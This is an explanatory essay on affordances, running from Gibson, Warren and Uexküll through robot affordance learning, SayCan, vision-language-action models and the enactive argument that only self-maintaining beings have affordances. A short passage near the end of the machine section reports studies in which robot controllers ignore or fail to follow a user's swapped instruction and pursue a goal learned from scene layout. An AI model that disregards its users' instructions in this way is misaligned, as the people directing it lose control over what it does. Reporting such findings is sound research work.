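# Affordances in artificial systems: meaningful perception or imitation

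## What an affordance is and what the dispute is about

An affordance is a possibility for action, good or bad, that surroundings offer to a creature with a given body and abilities. A staircase offers climbing to someone whose legs are long enough, and a cliff edge offers a fall. The idea comes from the psychology of perception, where it helps explain how animals get around without first identifying everything around them. Designers and roboticists later adopted it, and engineers now build machines that pick out such possibilities from a camera image and act on them. For example, a robot arm finds the handle of a mug, and a robot vacuum cleaner finds its way back to the charger.

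Philosophers, biologists and roboticists disagree about what these machines are doing. A thirsty dog benefits from finding water. It is much less clear that anything leaves a vacuum cleaner better or worse off, and if nothing does, the machine may only be imitating what the dog does. The dispute is about significance, meaning that something matters to the system itself, so that things can go well or badly for it. Some writers hold that only beings that keep themselves in existence have affordances in the full sense. Others think a fit between body and surroundings is enough, and a third group would accept goals that a machine has acquired in training. All of them can agree on how to describe the machine's affordance-like behaviour, meaning behaviour that fits what the surroundings offer.

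### Gibson's definition

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the American psychologist James J. Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it provides to an animal, "either for good or ill". Dictionaries had only the verb "afford", so he made up the noun to refer to the animal and the environment at once. He wrote that the word implies that the two are complementary.

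Gibson's plainest example is the ground. A surface will hold an animal up if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units. But "large enough" depends on the animal's size and "rigid enough" on its weight, so a pond's surface can support a water bug but not a cow. Likewise, a flat, rigid surface at knee height is something to sit on, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same bench can be a seat for one and not the other. A human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. For this reason, Gibson denied that anyone could measure an affordance as physicists measure properties, without reference to an animal.

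Gibson also denied that needs create affordances. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites posting only when a person has a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, whether or not they have a letter to post. The need may determine whether somebody notices the postbox, but it doesn't change what the postbox affords.

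Both sides of the argument about machines can find support in Gibson's account. If affordances do not vary with need, perhaps a thing without needs can have them too. But Gibson defined affordances in terms of good and ill, and he insisted that everything in the environment has some affordance for benefit or injury *to someone*. He wrote about animals and never had to say whether a robot could count as someone in this sense.

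Gibson also held that the structure of the light reaching an animal's eye already carries information about what a surface offers, relative to the animal's body, so the animal can perceive this without inference. The theories he opposed say that the eye delivers bare sensations of colour and shape, and the mind adds meaning afterwards. On Gibson's account, the animal doesn't need a name for the object either. A person can see how to use a stone as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, whatever they call it. Many cognitive scientists reject this account and think that the brain has to build an internal representation of what an object is good for. The dispute matters for machines because nearly all of them compute their answer, but it is about how a system finds affordances and leaves open whether they mean anything to that system.

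### Steps and legs

In 1984, William Warren measured the fit between body and surroundings. He chose stairs because the fit could be described with two lengths, the height of the riser (the vertical part of one step) and the length of the climber's leg. In one of his three experiments, short and tall people judged by eye which risers they could climb on two feet. He used a biomechanical model of the climbing leg to predict where the boundary between climbable and unclimbable risers should fall.

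In centimetres the two groups drew the line in different places, as anyone would expect. Once Warren divided riser height by leg length, the difference disappeared. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) give the critical value as 0.88 for tall and short alike. Writing $R$ for the riser and $L$ for the leg, the highest step that looks climbable is

$$R_{\text{max}} = 0.88 \times L.$$

*Climbability* explains that Warren calculated leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height. A woman who measures 160 cm standing and 85 cm sitting has a leg length of 75 cm, so her limit is 0.88 × 75 = 66 cm. A man who measures 186 cm standing and 96 cm sitting has a leg length of 90 cm and a limit of about 79 cm. A 70 cm step is too high for her because the ratio of step height to leg length is 70/75, or 0.93. He can climb the same step because his ratio is 70/90, or 0.78. The difference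 comes from their leg lengths, not from a mistake by either person.

The other experiments dealt with comfort. Warren measured how much energy people used in climbing and found the riser height that required the least, again as a proportion of leg length. The risers that people preferred by eye were close to this height. So people seem to perceive both the limit of what their bodies can do and what they can do with little effort.

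Warren's method matters more than the exact ratio. Later experimenters found that the ratio did not fit the choices of older adults, whose stiffness and strength presumably matter as well as their leg length, and in one experiment with projected pictures of steps, tall and short observers gave much the same judgements. Still, Warren's design made a comparison that argument alone could not, between what people *could* climb, according to the model, and what they *thought* they could climb. It therefore treated the possibility of climbing and the perception of that possibility as separate quantities. The possibility by itself requires little. A two-legged robot has a highest climbable step too, and an engineer could work out its ratio without considering whether getting to the top would do the robot any good.

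### Disposition or relation

Warren's ratio makes it hard to say whether the affordance is in the world or in the climber, because 0.78 relates the height of the riser to the length of the climber's leg and is not a property of either alone.

In 1992, Michael Turvey proposed that an affordance is a disposition of something in the environment, that is, a property that shows itself only when the right partner and conditions are present. Glass is always fragile but breaks only when something strikes it. Similarly, a stair is climbable even when nobody is near it. Ecological psychologists call the animal's matching property, here its capacity to climb, an effectivity. More formally, suppose a thing $X$ (the stair) has a property $p$ and an animal $Z$ has a property $q$. If $X$ and $Z$ together show a third property $r$ (the actual climbing) that neither has alone, then $p$ is the affordance and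 $q$ is the effectivity.

Thomas Stoffregen disagreed in 2003, arguing that affordances are emergent properties of the animal-environment system as a whole, much as 0.78 is a fact about this man and this step together. If an affordance were a property of the stair alone, a person who perceived it would still have to find out about her own legs and combine the two, which looks very much like the inference Gibson wanted to do without.

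In the same year, Anthony Chemero proposed that affordances are relations between the abilities of animals and features of the environment. Being taller than someone is a relation of this sort, since it is real but not located in either person. Chemero also objected to treating abilities as dispositions, because an ability can fail even when the conditions are right. Someone who can climb stairs sometimes trips, whereas soluble salt always dissolves in the right conditions.

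Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, traces the split to Gibson's chapter, which first describes affordances as things the environment furnishes and two pages later calls them neither objective nor subjective, "or it is both if you like". The debate remains open. Borowiecki cites one complaint that Stoffregen's definition has lost its connection with opportunities for action, and another, from Baggs and Chemero in 2019, that "no one knows what affordances are anymore". On his reading, the camps still agree that affordances depend on the organism and have to do with action.

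The choice between these accounts matters for machines, because they can easily satisfy Turvey's. A charging dock and a robot have matching metal contacts, and current flows when they touch. If Turvey's scheme is extended beyond animals, the dock's disposition is an affordance and the robot's is the matching effectivity. Chemero's account requires more, because an ability can go wrong. Judging that a performance went wrong requires a norm, a standard by which behaviour counts as success or failure, so we need to explain where the robot's norm comes from. If the only standard is what the manufacturer wanted, the robot has an ability in a weaker sense than the person on the stairs.

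None of the accounts adequately defines "action". Borowiecki points out that ecological psychologists explain affordances in terms of actions and actions in terms of affordances, and define neither independently. He proposes treating actions as observable bodily movements together with their neural correlates. That definition may work for experiments on people, but in this dispute it would imply that neither the robot nor a bacterium can act, because neither has a nervous system. Few of those who doubt machines would accept that conclusion about bacteria.

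### The tick's world

Decades before Gibson, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll asked which parts of the surroundings exist for an animal. He used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment", to mean the surroundings as they exist for a particular organism. His best-known example was the tick, which he used in a short book published in 1934.

A female tick that has mated climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes and finds her way up by sensing light through her skin. Then she waits, for a very long time if necessary. Uexküll reported that a laboratory in Rostock had kept ticks alive for eighteen years without a meal. When a mammal passes underneath, the butyric acid from its skin glands makes her let go. If she lands on hair, its touch makes her start crawling. When she comes to a warm, bare patch, she bores in and drinks. Taste plays no part, and she will drink other liquids through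 a membrane if the temperature is right. After the meal she drops off, lays her eggs and dies.

During the hunt, the tick responds to only three signals in the wood: an acid, a touch and warmth. Each one sets off an act that brings her to where the next signal can reach her. The colour of the deer and the song of the birds are not part of her Umwelt. Her world is very poor, and Uexküll thought this made her so reliable.

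An engineer could copy the tick's whole sequence of behaviour with a chemical sensor, a switch and a thermometer. Uexküll knew this, but he argued that the tick is the operator of a machine rather than a machine itself. By this he meant that she is a subject for whom the acid is a sign of something. Her behaviour does not prove this, because the copy would behave the same way, but his idea of a subject offers a way to describe what the copy might lack.

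Gibson defined an animal's niche as a set of affordances and warned, without naming Uexküll, against confusing it with a subjective world that the species is supposed to inhabit. He held that all animals live in one environment, which existed before any of them. Uexküll started from what matters to the organism, whereas Gibson started from what the surroundings offer. Someone who follows Uexküll will therefore want to know whether a robot has a subjective world before granting that it has any affordances. A follower of Gibson can naturally begin with how the robot fits its surroundings and postpone, perhaps indefinitely, the question of whether it is a subject.

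### Four questions that run together

Much of the disagreement about machines comes from treating four questions as one: whether a possibility for action exists, whether a system detects it, whether it matters to the system, and whether the system is conscious of it.

A danger can exist for someone, be detected, matter to her, and be consciously felt, and the example of a carbon monoxide alarm in a bedroom separates these fairly well. The gas can kill the person asleep in the bed, so the danger exists for her. She does not detect the gas, because it has no smell, but it matters to her a great deal even while she is conscious of nothing. The alarm detects the gas, but the gas cannot harm it, and nobody supposes that the alarm feels any concern.

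Gibson's chapter contains examples that support most of the same distinctions. In the visual cliff experiments, Richard Walk and Gibson's wife, Eleanor, tested infants at a drop covered with glass strong enough to hold them. Many infants patted the glass but still refused to crawl onto it, because the light reaching their eyes was the light that comes from a real drop. They failed to perceive support that existed. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake, perceiving a way through that does not exist.

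Gibson also distinguished benefit from feeling. Whether an animal enjoys eating a substance does not always match whether the substance nourishes or poisons it. He wrote that benefits and injuries are properties of things with reference to an observer, not properties of the observer's experiences. *To see things is to perceive what they afford*, an article on his concept, likewise stresses that the affordances of things are not experiential.

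Some philosophers would not separate the question of significance from the question of consciousness. They hold that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, so the sleeper has something to lose only because she will wake up, or would have. That is a substantial claim and needs an argument, and it is better to keep the questions apart until somebody has given one. Three cases show how much the answers to the two questions can differ.

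A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards sugar, though it cannot steer. It swims in a roughly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. Receptors on its surface allow it to compare the sugar concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it drifts towards the sugar. The sugar is food for the bacterium, and the bacterium detects it, although it also swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest. Most parties grant that finding food matters to the cell in some sense, because a cell without food eventually dies, but they disagree about why it matters. One school points to autopoiesis, the continual production by a living system of the components and boundary that make it up. A determined sceptic could reply that there is only chemistry here and that "matters" is a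 figure of speech. Whether the bacterium is conscious of anything remains wide open, but hardly anyone in the debate about affordances bases an argument on the claim that it is.

The second case is a robot driving to its charger. When the battery falls below a set level, the program interrupts the robot's current task and sends it to the dock, which it finds using a stored map or an infrared beacon. The dock fits the robot's contacts, so a possibility of charging exists, at least if the definition extends beyond animals. The robot's sensors detect the dock. Few people think that the robot feels hungry, and the dispute is almost entirely about whether charging matters to it. The case is closely parallel to that of the bacterium, because in both a store of energy runs down and the system acts to refill it. But a robot with a flat battery does not decay. It stays where it stopped until someone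 carries it to the dock, then works as before, and the person inconvenienced is its owner. The hardest question about this case is how important that difference is.

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text that answers in words about what it is shown. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it correctly reports that the chair is something to sit on. But the model can't sit, so the affordance in the picture is one that exists for people. Whether the model has any affordances of its own, beyond whatever a prompt might be said to offer a system that produces text, is disputed. It is also disputed whether the model detects the affordance that the chair has for people. The model may have picked up the features that make a surface fit to sit on, or it may have learned that the word "chair" often appears near the word "sit", and a correct answer about an ordinary chair fits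 both explanations. Its answer about a strange object, such as a tree stump or a chair with a cracked leg, would be better evidence.

People often perceive affordances for others, so the fact that the affordance belongs to somebody else is not enough reason to dismiss the model. Gibson thought that a child begins to be socialised only when she sees what things offer to other people as well as to herself. But he had the child start from her own case, by walking, sitting and grasping with her own body. The model has learned from a very large record of what chairs are to people, without ever having a body that could sit in one.

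## How machines are built to detect possibilities for action

Unlike the vision-language model in the kitchen example, a robot with an arm can push an object and register what happens. Roboticists began with this kind of trial, and later engineers added rewards, language models and very large collections of recorded movements. Every method needs a goal, some account of what the robot's body can do, and a measure of success, but the methods differ a good deal in where these come from.

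### Learning by pushing and lifting

In 2003, a robot arm learned how objects roll by trying four actions several times on each of four objects. It learned that a bottle rolls at right angles to its long axis and a toy car rolls along its own. But it stored this knowledge separately for each object and didn't link it to the object's appearance, so it had no basis for predicting how a new object would roll.

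A group of roboticists working on a European project called MACS proposed a remedy in 2007. They wrote each of a robot's experiences as

$$(\text{effect}, (\text{entity}, \text{behaviour})).$$

The entity is what the sensors register before the robot moves, the behaviour is the movement routine the robot runs, and the effect is the change the sensors register afterwards. A robot that lifts a black can with its right hand stores (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)). It can't make predictions from a single record, so it gathers many, including failures, and merges those with the same effect. If it has lifted both a black can and a blue can, colour doesn't matter, and it can expect to lift a green can too. If the left hand works as well as the right, the choice of hand doesn't matter either. An affordance, on this definition, is the relation between the merged groups. To use it, the robot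 starts from the effect it needs and looks up which objects and movements would produce that effect.

This puts the relation inside the robot, which Gibson's followers might well dislike. The group replied that Gibson had objected to building a general model of the world and inferring affordances from it, whereas their robot stored only relations. They acknowledged that to merge the two cans, the robot must already treat "a blue blob rose" and "a red blob rose" as the same effect, and that how it could learn this at the same time as everything else remained an open problem. In their experiments, they coded the effects by hand.

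In the main experiment, a wheeled robot learned which ways it could drive through a room full of balls, boxes and cylinders. A direction counted as passable if the robot could keep moving, even if it rolled a ball aside, so the task involved more than avoiding obstacles. A range scanner divided the view into a 30 × 30 grid, and a program computed 39 features for each square, 35,100 numbers in all. The robot then made one of seven preset movements, and its wheel readings showed whether it had got through. After practice in 2,000 random arrangements, it predicted the outcome correctly about 95% of the time in 1,000 new ones, and only about 1% of the numbers were relevant to its predictions.

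The group also set two boxes in front of the robot with a gap between them, borrowing the idea from a study in which Warren and a colleague asked people which openings they could walk through. The narrowest gap the robot treated as passable depended on the robot's width, but the robot had no stored figure for its width and no concept of a gap. An observer could have worked out a ratio like Warren's for stairs, but the robot had only a mapping from scanner features to success or failure.

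Nobody gave this robot a description of its body, but its body shaped the data because it had to fit through the gaps. The experimenters supplied the seven movements, the definition of getting through, and the task of going forward with as few turns as possible. In 2003, other researchers tried a different measure of success. Their simulated robot rated each action by its effect on certain internal variables that its control program was meant to keep in balance, though the designers had still chosen those variables.

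### An intended outcome and a tolerance

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state. They tend to assume that every action is available in every state. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) used affordances to narrow the set of actions considered in each state.

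Their definition starts from an intent. For an action $a$ in a state $s$, the intent $I_a(s)$ is the probability distribution over next states that the action ought to bring about. What really follows is another distribution, $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The action satisfies its intent to degree $\epsilon$ if

$$d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon, \qquad d(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

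The distance $d$ runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The affordances are all the state-action pairs that pass this test.

Suppose the robot is driving to its charger (the numbers here are invented). The action is "dock", and the intent is to end up on the contacts with certainty. From the middle of an empty room, the robot reaches the contacts 90% of the time and otherwise stops just beside the dock. The distance is ½(|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1. If the designer has set $\epsilon$ at 0.2, docking is an affordance in that state. If someone then leaves a suitcase in the way and the success rate drops to 30%, the distance rises to 0.7 and docking is no longer an affordance. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, docking would not have been an affordance even in the empty room.

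Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately kept the intent apart from the reward. A coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who ought to be going to bed, for whom the reward for drinking it might be negative. This is close to Gibson's point about the postbox. The separation has a practical use too, since the same affordances still apply when a designer changes the reward. (Whether a reward could give a machine goals of its own is another matter.)

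A robot that considers fewer actions plans faster and has fewer consequences to learn. The risk is that it plans as if each intended outcome will really happen. The paper proves that the value lost in this way is at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In this result $\epsilon$ is the worst error over all states and actions, added up without the factor of a half. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that the total discounted reward can never exceed 10. An error of 0.01 costs at most 1.8. With an error of 0.1 the limit is 18, which is more than there is to lose, so the guarantee is empty.

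The intent serves as the goal. The theory takes it as given, and it can come from a designer in advance, a person during operation, a planning program or learning. The formula has no separate term for the body, because the probabilities $P$ already combine the robot's abilities with the state of the room. Whether an action counts as successful depends on $d$ and $\epsilon$, and somebody has to choose both. The formula isn't restricted to machines. One could treat the runs and tumbles of *E. coli* as actions, but each would need an intent, and the definition doesn't specify where a bacterium's intent would come from.

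### A language model with a robot's track record

By 2022 a language model could write a sensible plan for cleaning up a spilled drink, but it had no information about the robot that would carry out the plan. It might recommend a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that had none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system that multiplies two probabilities.

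Engineers first gave the robot a list of short skills, each with a label such as "find a sponge". The language model doesn't write a plan freely. It scores every label on the list, giving the probability $p(\ell \mid i)$ that the label $\ell$ is the right next step for the instruction $i$. A second network takes in the camera image and estimates $p(c \mid s,\ell)$, the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state $s$. The robot runs the skill with the highest product,

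$$p(c \mid s,\ell)\times p(\ell \mid i).$$

The second estimate comes from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If later rewards count in full, the average reward for using a skill in a given state equals its chance of success there. Ahn and colleagues therefore called this estimate an affordance function.

Suppose someone reports a spilled drink and no sponge is in view. All the numbers below are invented.

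| Skill | Right next step? | Can the robot do it now? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the robot used only the language model's score, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the two scores makes "find a sponge" the best choice instead. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the text, and both networks score the whole list again. With the sponge now in front of the camera, the estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.85 and the language model's score to 0.60. Their product, 0.51, is now the highest on the list, so the robot picks up the sponge. The cycle ends when "done" has the highest product.

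The team tried 101 instructions on a wheeled robot with one arm, in an office kitchen and in a mock-up of it where the robot had learned its skills. The system chose a valid plan for 84% of the instructions in the mock-up and carried out 74%, compared with 81% and 60% in the real kitchen. Without the affordance function, valid plans in the mock-up fell from 84% to 67%. The difference was largest for eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, for instance whether it was already holding the can. The full system planned 64% of these correctly, and the language model alone planned 18%. This is good evidence that the affordance function added information that the words did not contain, but it was still far from reliable and caused most of the remaining failures on these instructions.

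In SayCan, the user sets the goal, within a set of skills that the engineers chose. The affordance function reflects the robot's body because it draws on records of what happened when the robot tried each skill. Three human raters watched a video of each attempt, and it counted as a success if two of them agreed that it had succeeded. Strictly speaking, the function therefore predicts whether two out of three raters would judge an attempt successful.

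### From pictures to movements

Newer systems don't use the list of skills. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's output as a special kind of language made up of commands that steer the robot.

*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) gives a short history of the type. RT-1 showed the benefit of training one network on many tasks. RT-2 started with a network already trained on images and text, and had it produce movements as tokens, the small units in which such networks process text. A later model, π0, produces continuous movements by flow matching, a technique that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step into a usable trajectory. Its successor, π0.5, was trained on data from several kinds of robot and from the web, and could carry out long tasks in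 homes that were not in its training data.

The training data are mostly recordings of robot movements, along with images and text. X Square Robot (2026) trained its Wall-OSS-0.5 model on its own recordings of objects being handled, public recordings from many types of robot, and 90 million samples that combine text with other data such as images. The network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, so during training a movement counts as good if it resembles the recording.

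Some of these models also compute an affordance map. This is usually a grid laid over the camera image, in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1 for how suitable that spot is for the requested action. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) uses such a map in a network with three parts. The first combines the image with the instruction. The second predicts which object to handle, where on it to act (the map) and the object's three-dimensional shape and position. The third uses all of this and the current state of the robot's joints to generate a short run of movements. The training included 8.8 million examples of locating or pointing to the right object or part. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 1.5% over the π0 model they built on in a standard set of simulated tasks, and 38.2% in a version that varies the conditions. The map seems to help most when the scene differs from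 those the robot was trained on.

The robot's joint readings go directly to the part that generates movements, bypassing the part that draws the map. The map therefore depends on the picture and the words, not on the current state of the robot's body. The robot's general capacities can still influence the map through the training examples, but this connection is looser than in Warren's ratio, which includes the climber's leg length.

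Training the network also requires maps for it to imitate. *MAST-VLA* (2026) computes them from a fixed depth camera, which records each point's colour and distance. A program converts the points into the robot's coordinates and builds the target map from the geometry. Where the camera returned no depth, the program estimates it from neighbouring points and gives the estimate less weight in training.

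A map can guide movement in several ways. AffordanceVLA gives it to the network that moves the arm as one more input. *UniRAP* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to propose grips. The model takes an image or video and an instruction, marks the part to hold, and proposes grips within the marked region, each with a centre, an angle, an opening width and a quality score. These numbers describe a gripper, so the form of the output depends on the robot's body. Because examples of grips with matching text are scarce, Li and colleagues trained the model in four stages, beginning with the much more plentiful data on outlining objects.

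*Nav4Manip* (2026) maps the floor instead of the object. It divides the area around the robot into 32 × 32 cells and estimates, for each position and heading, how likely the robot is to handle the object successfully if it stops there. The robot uses the high values to choose which way to drive and where to stop. This map is the closest to the older idea of an affordance as a fact about one particular body, because it predicts the success of the robot that will use it.

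Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models*, take a model like the one used on the kitchen chair and, without further training, use it to map the part of an object that people use for an action such as "sit on". They ask the model which part that is and record how strongly each word, or piece of a word, in its answer draws on each patch of the image. They then discard the weight on patches outside the object and keep the map for the piece of text with the most weight left. For sitting on a bed, the map highlights the mattress. For a motorcycle, the method separates the seat, for sitting, from the handle, for pushing. On a benchmark with annotated regions, it outscored earlier methods that had been trained for this task.

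A map of this kind shows that the model connects its knowledge to particular parts of the picture, beyond just associating the word "chair" with "sit". The evidence is uneven, though, because even in the larger of two models, 37.6% of the selected pieces of text were fillers such as "a" or "the". The possible actions are also those of a human body, because Lee and colleagues ask the model what people do.

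It is unclear whether an affordance map makes a robot better at its tasks. *Affordance2Action* (2026) compared otherwise similar controllers on a real robot arm, in four tasks with ten trials each. The arm succeeded in 26 of 40 trials when the map was an explicit input and in 22 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With maps from an older method it succeeded in only 16, and the paper notes that a map which highlights the wrong part can mislead the controller. *KAM-WM* (2026), which also uses affordance maps, found large drops in success under harder conditions, from 85% to 35% at handing over a block and from 39% to zero at moving a stapler onto a pad. In the hard conditions, its robot was far better than π0 at handing over a microphone (80% against 13%) but worse at lifting a pot (17% against 36%).

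### How often the robots succeed

Most of the newest success rates come from the developers themselves. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) covers WALL-OSS-1.0, which succeeds the Wall-OSS model described above. Its maker announced it on 23 November 2026. The tasks included handling unfamiliar objects, using tools and coordinating two arms. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) and *AffordanceWAM* (2026) present world-action models, which learn both how to move and how to predict changes in a scene. All the figures below are for physical robots.

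| Reported by | Tasks | Success | Rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exame | 312 tasks, with no preparation for any particular one | 55.1% | – |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* | Four tasks, including passing a block and unscrewing a cap | 78.8% | 65.0% (π0.5) |
| *AffordanceWAM* | Five simple tasks: choosing objects and targets by category, colour or shape | 74.7% | 42.7% (Cosmos Policy) |
| *AffordanceWAM* | Closing a drawer | 80.0% | 46.7% (Cosmos Policy) |
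| *AffordanceWAM* | Picking up and placing all three fruits | 53.3% | 26.7% (Cosmos Policy) |
| *AffordanceWAM* | Arranging a flower | 20.0% | 6.7% (Cosmos Policy) |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the systems. A rate of 78.8% on four tasks may well be less impressive than 55.1% on 312, and Exame cautions that the 55.1% figure comes from the manufacturer and is not the chance that the robot would obey any given instruction in a home. Some of the samples may also be small. The last three rows for *AffordanceWAM* are consistent with fifteen attempts per task, which would mean that successes on the flower task rose from one to three. Performance still drops on unfamiliar tasks. In a simulated kitchen benchmark, *World Dreamer v5-lite* succeeded on 80.8% of single-step tasks seen in training, 60.0% of familiar multi-step tasks and 30.6% of unfamiliar ones.

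General-purpose language models can now also control a robot by writing code for it. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports on a test that the firm Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026, in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid while separate software kept it upright. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in total. Every robot that got a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between its palms. These models can easily describe what a handle is for, but they often fail to close the robot's simulated fingers around objects.

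In all these trials people decided what would count as success and meant to set the robot's goal through an instruction. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested what happens when the instruction and the scene point to different tasks. One type of controller followed the instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene also identified the task, the controller learned to ignore the instruction, and it never followed the new one after the experimenters swapped it. π0.5 followed the swapped instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. When a user gives such a robot an instruction, it may therefore pursue a goal it learned from the arrangement of objects in its training data.

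## The view that only self-maintaining beings have affordances

People supplied the goals or the measure of success for all the robots described so far. Some philosophers and biologists think better training could not give a robot goals of its own, because only things that have to keep themselves in existence have such goals. They also think surroundings can offer good or ill only to something with its own goals. On their view, a bacterium has affordances, but a robot that charges its battery does not.

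Many who hold this view belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which tries to explain the mind from how living things are organised. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied the school's argument to robots. They accepted that a robot needs a loop between sensors and motors, so that what it does changes what it senses next, but denied that this loop is enough. A thermostat also has such a loop, and few people would say that it literally cares about the temperature.

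### How a cell comes to have something at stake

The argument begins with autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. In the version Froese and Ziemke use, the components of an autopoietic system must keep regenerating the network of processes that produces them, and they must mark the system off as a distinct unit. A cell meets both conditions because its chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane stops the reacting chemicals from drifting apart.

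*E. coli* breaks down sugar and uses the energy and material to build proteins and fats. Some of these go into the membrane, and others become the receptors it uses to detect sugar and the filaments it uses to swim. The sugar it finds now therefore helps build the parts that it or its descendants will use to find sugar later.

Two works from 2015, a paper by Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio and a book by Alvaro Moreno and Mossio, describe this mutual dependence more exactly. They use "constraint" for anything that channels a process without changing during it. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) give two examples: an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction and comes out unaltered, and blood vessels, which direct oxygen around the body. Over longer periods, enzymes break down and vessels wear out, and the body has to replace or repair them. In a closure of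 constraints, each constraint is produced with the help of others in the same system. The system still takes in food and gives off waste, so it is not closed to matter or energy.

Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction in the eighteenth century. He argued that the parts of a watch and the parts of a tree both serve the whole, but only the tree's parts also produce one another.

A cell is precarious, meaning that its parts wear out and its organisation breaks down unless its own activity keeps renewing it. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Froese and Ziemke follow here, contrasted this with a machine, which exists whether or not it is running. "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence," he wrote. Some conditions help the cell renew itself and others hinder it. By this standard, which nobody had to set, sugar is good for *E. coli* and disinfectant is bad. Holders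 of the view thus use a fact about the cell to derive a norm that belongs to the cell itself.

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone gives too crude a norm. A system either continues to produce itself or it does not, so by this norm a starving cell would be doing as well as a well-fed one until it died. He therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself away from conditions that would destroy it.

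One can express his definition using a margin $m(t)$, the distance at time $t$ between the system's state and the edge of the range of states it can survive. Things are getting worse for the system when $m$ is falling and better when it is rising. In at least some circumstances when $m$ is small, an adaptive system distinguishes falling from rising and acts so that $m$ stops falling before it reaches zero. If the margin is 10 units and falls by 2 units a minute, the system has five minutes left. An action that halves the rate of fall gives it ten minutes, and an action that makes the margin rise removes the danger. Under this definition, conditions can be better or worse for a system even while it stays alive.

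Moreno and Mossio add that an organism must also control what happens at its own boundary, a condition that Roli and colleagues adopt. This control lets the organism select its response to its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it, which enactivists call sense-making. A sugar molecule, for example, has significance only in relation to something that needs to eat it, such as a cell. Uexküll called the surroundings that have significance for an organism its Umwelt, and these surroundings contain its affordances.

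*E. coli* doesn't fit Di Paolo's definition neatly. The receptors described earlier measure sugar outside the cell, not the cell's own margin of survival, and the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest. A cell that swam according to its own energy level would fit better. Someone defending the example could point to other regulation inside the cell, or say that evolution has made the receptors a good enough guide to food. But Froese and Ziemke distinguish adaptivity from behaviour that merely has useful evolutionary origins, so the appeal to evolution doesn't quite meet their requirement.

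### Where the charging robot falls short

Robots that recharge themselves existed before this argument was made. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) describes two electronic "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that W. Grey Walter built between 1948 and 1950. Each had a photoelectric cell and a touch sensor, and moved towards moderate light and away from bright light. When their batteries ran low, however, the bright light in their hutch attracted them and they went in to recharge, behaviour that it is natural to describe as hunger.

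On the enactive account, a robot that drives itself to a charger already fails at self-production. The battery powers the wheels and the wheels carry the battery to the charger, so the two depend on each other. But the wheels don't make the battery, and charging restores energy without replacing worn gears. People built the parts and have to repair them.

The robot isn't precarious either. Froese and Ziemke point out that it remains the same system after it runs out of power, which is what an engineer wants. They classify Walter's tortoises as non-precarious for this reason.

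The robot does better on adaptivity, at least formally. If $m$ is the charge left in the battery, the robot acts when $m$ is small and keeps it from reaching zero. The formula alone therefore can't distinguish the robot from the cell. Whether they differ depends on why the edge of the range counts as a limit for each.

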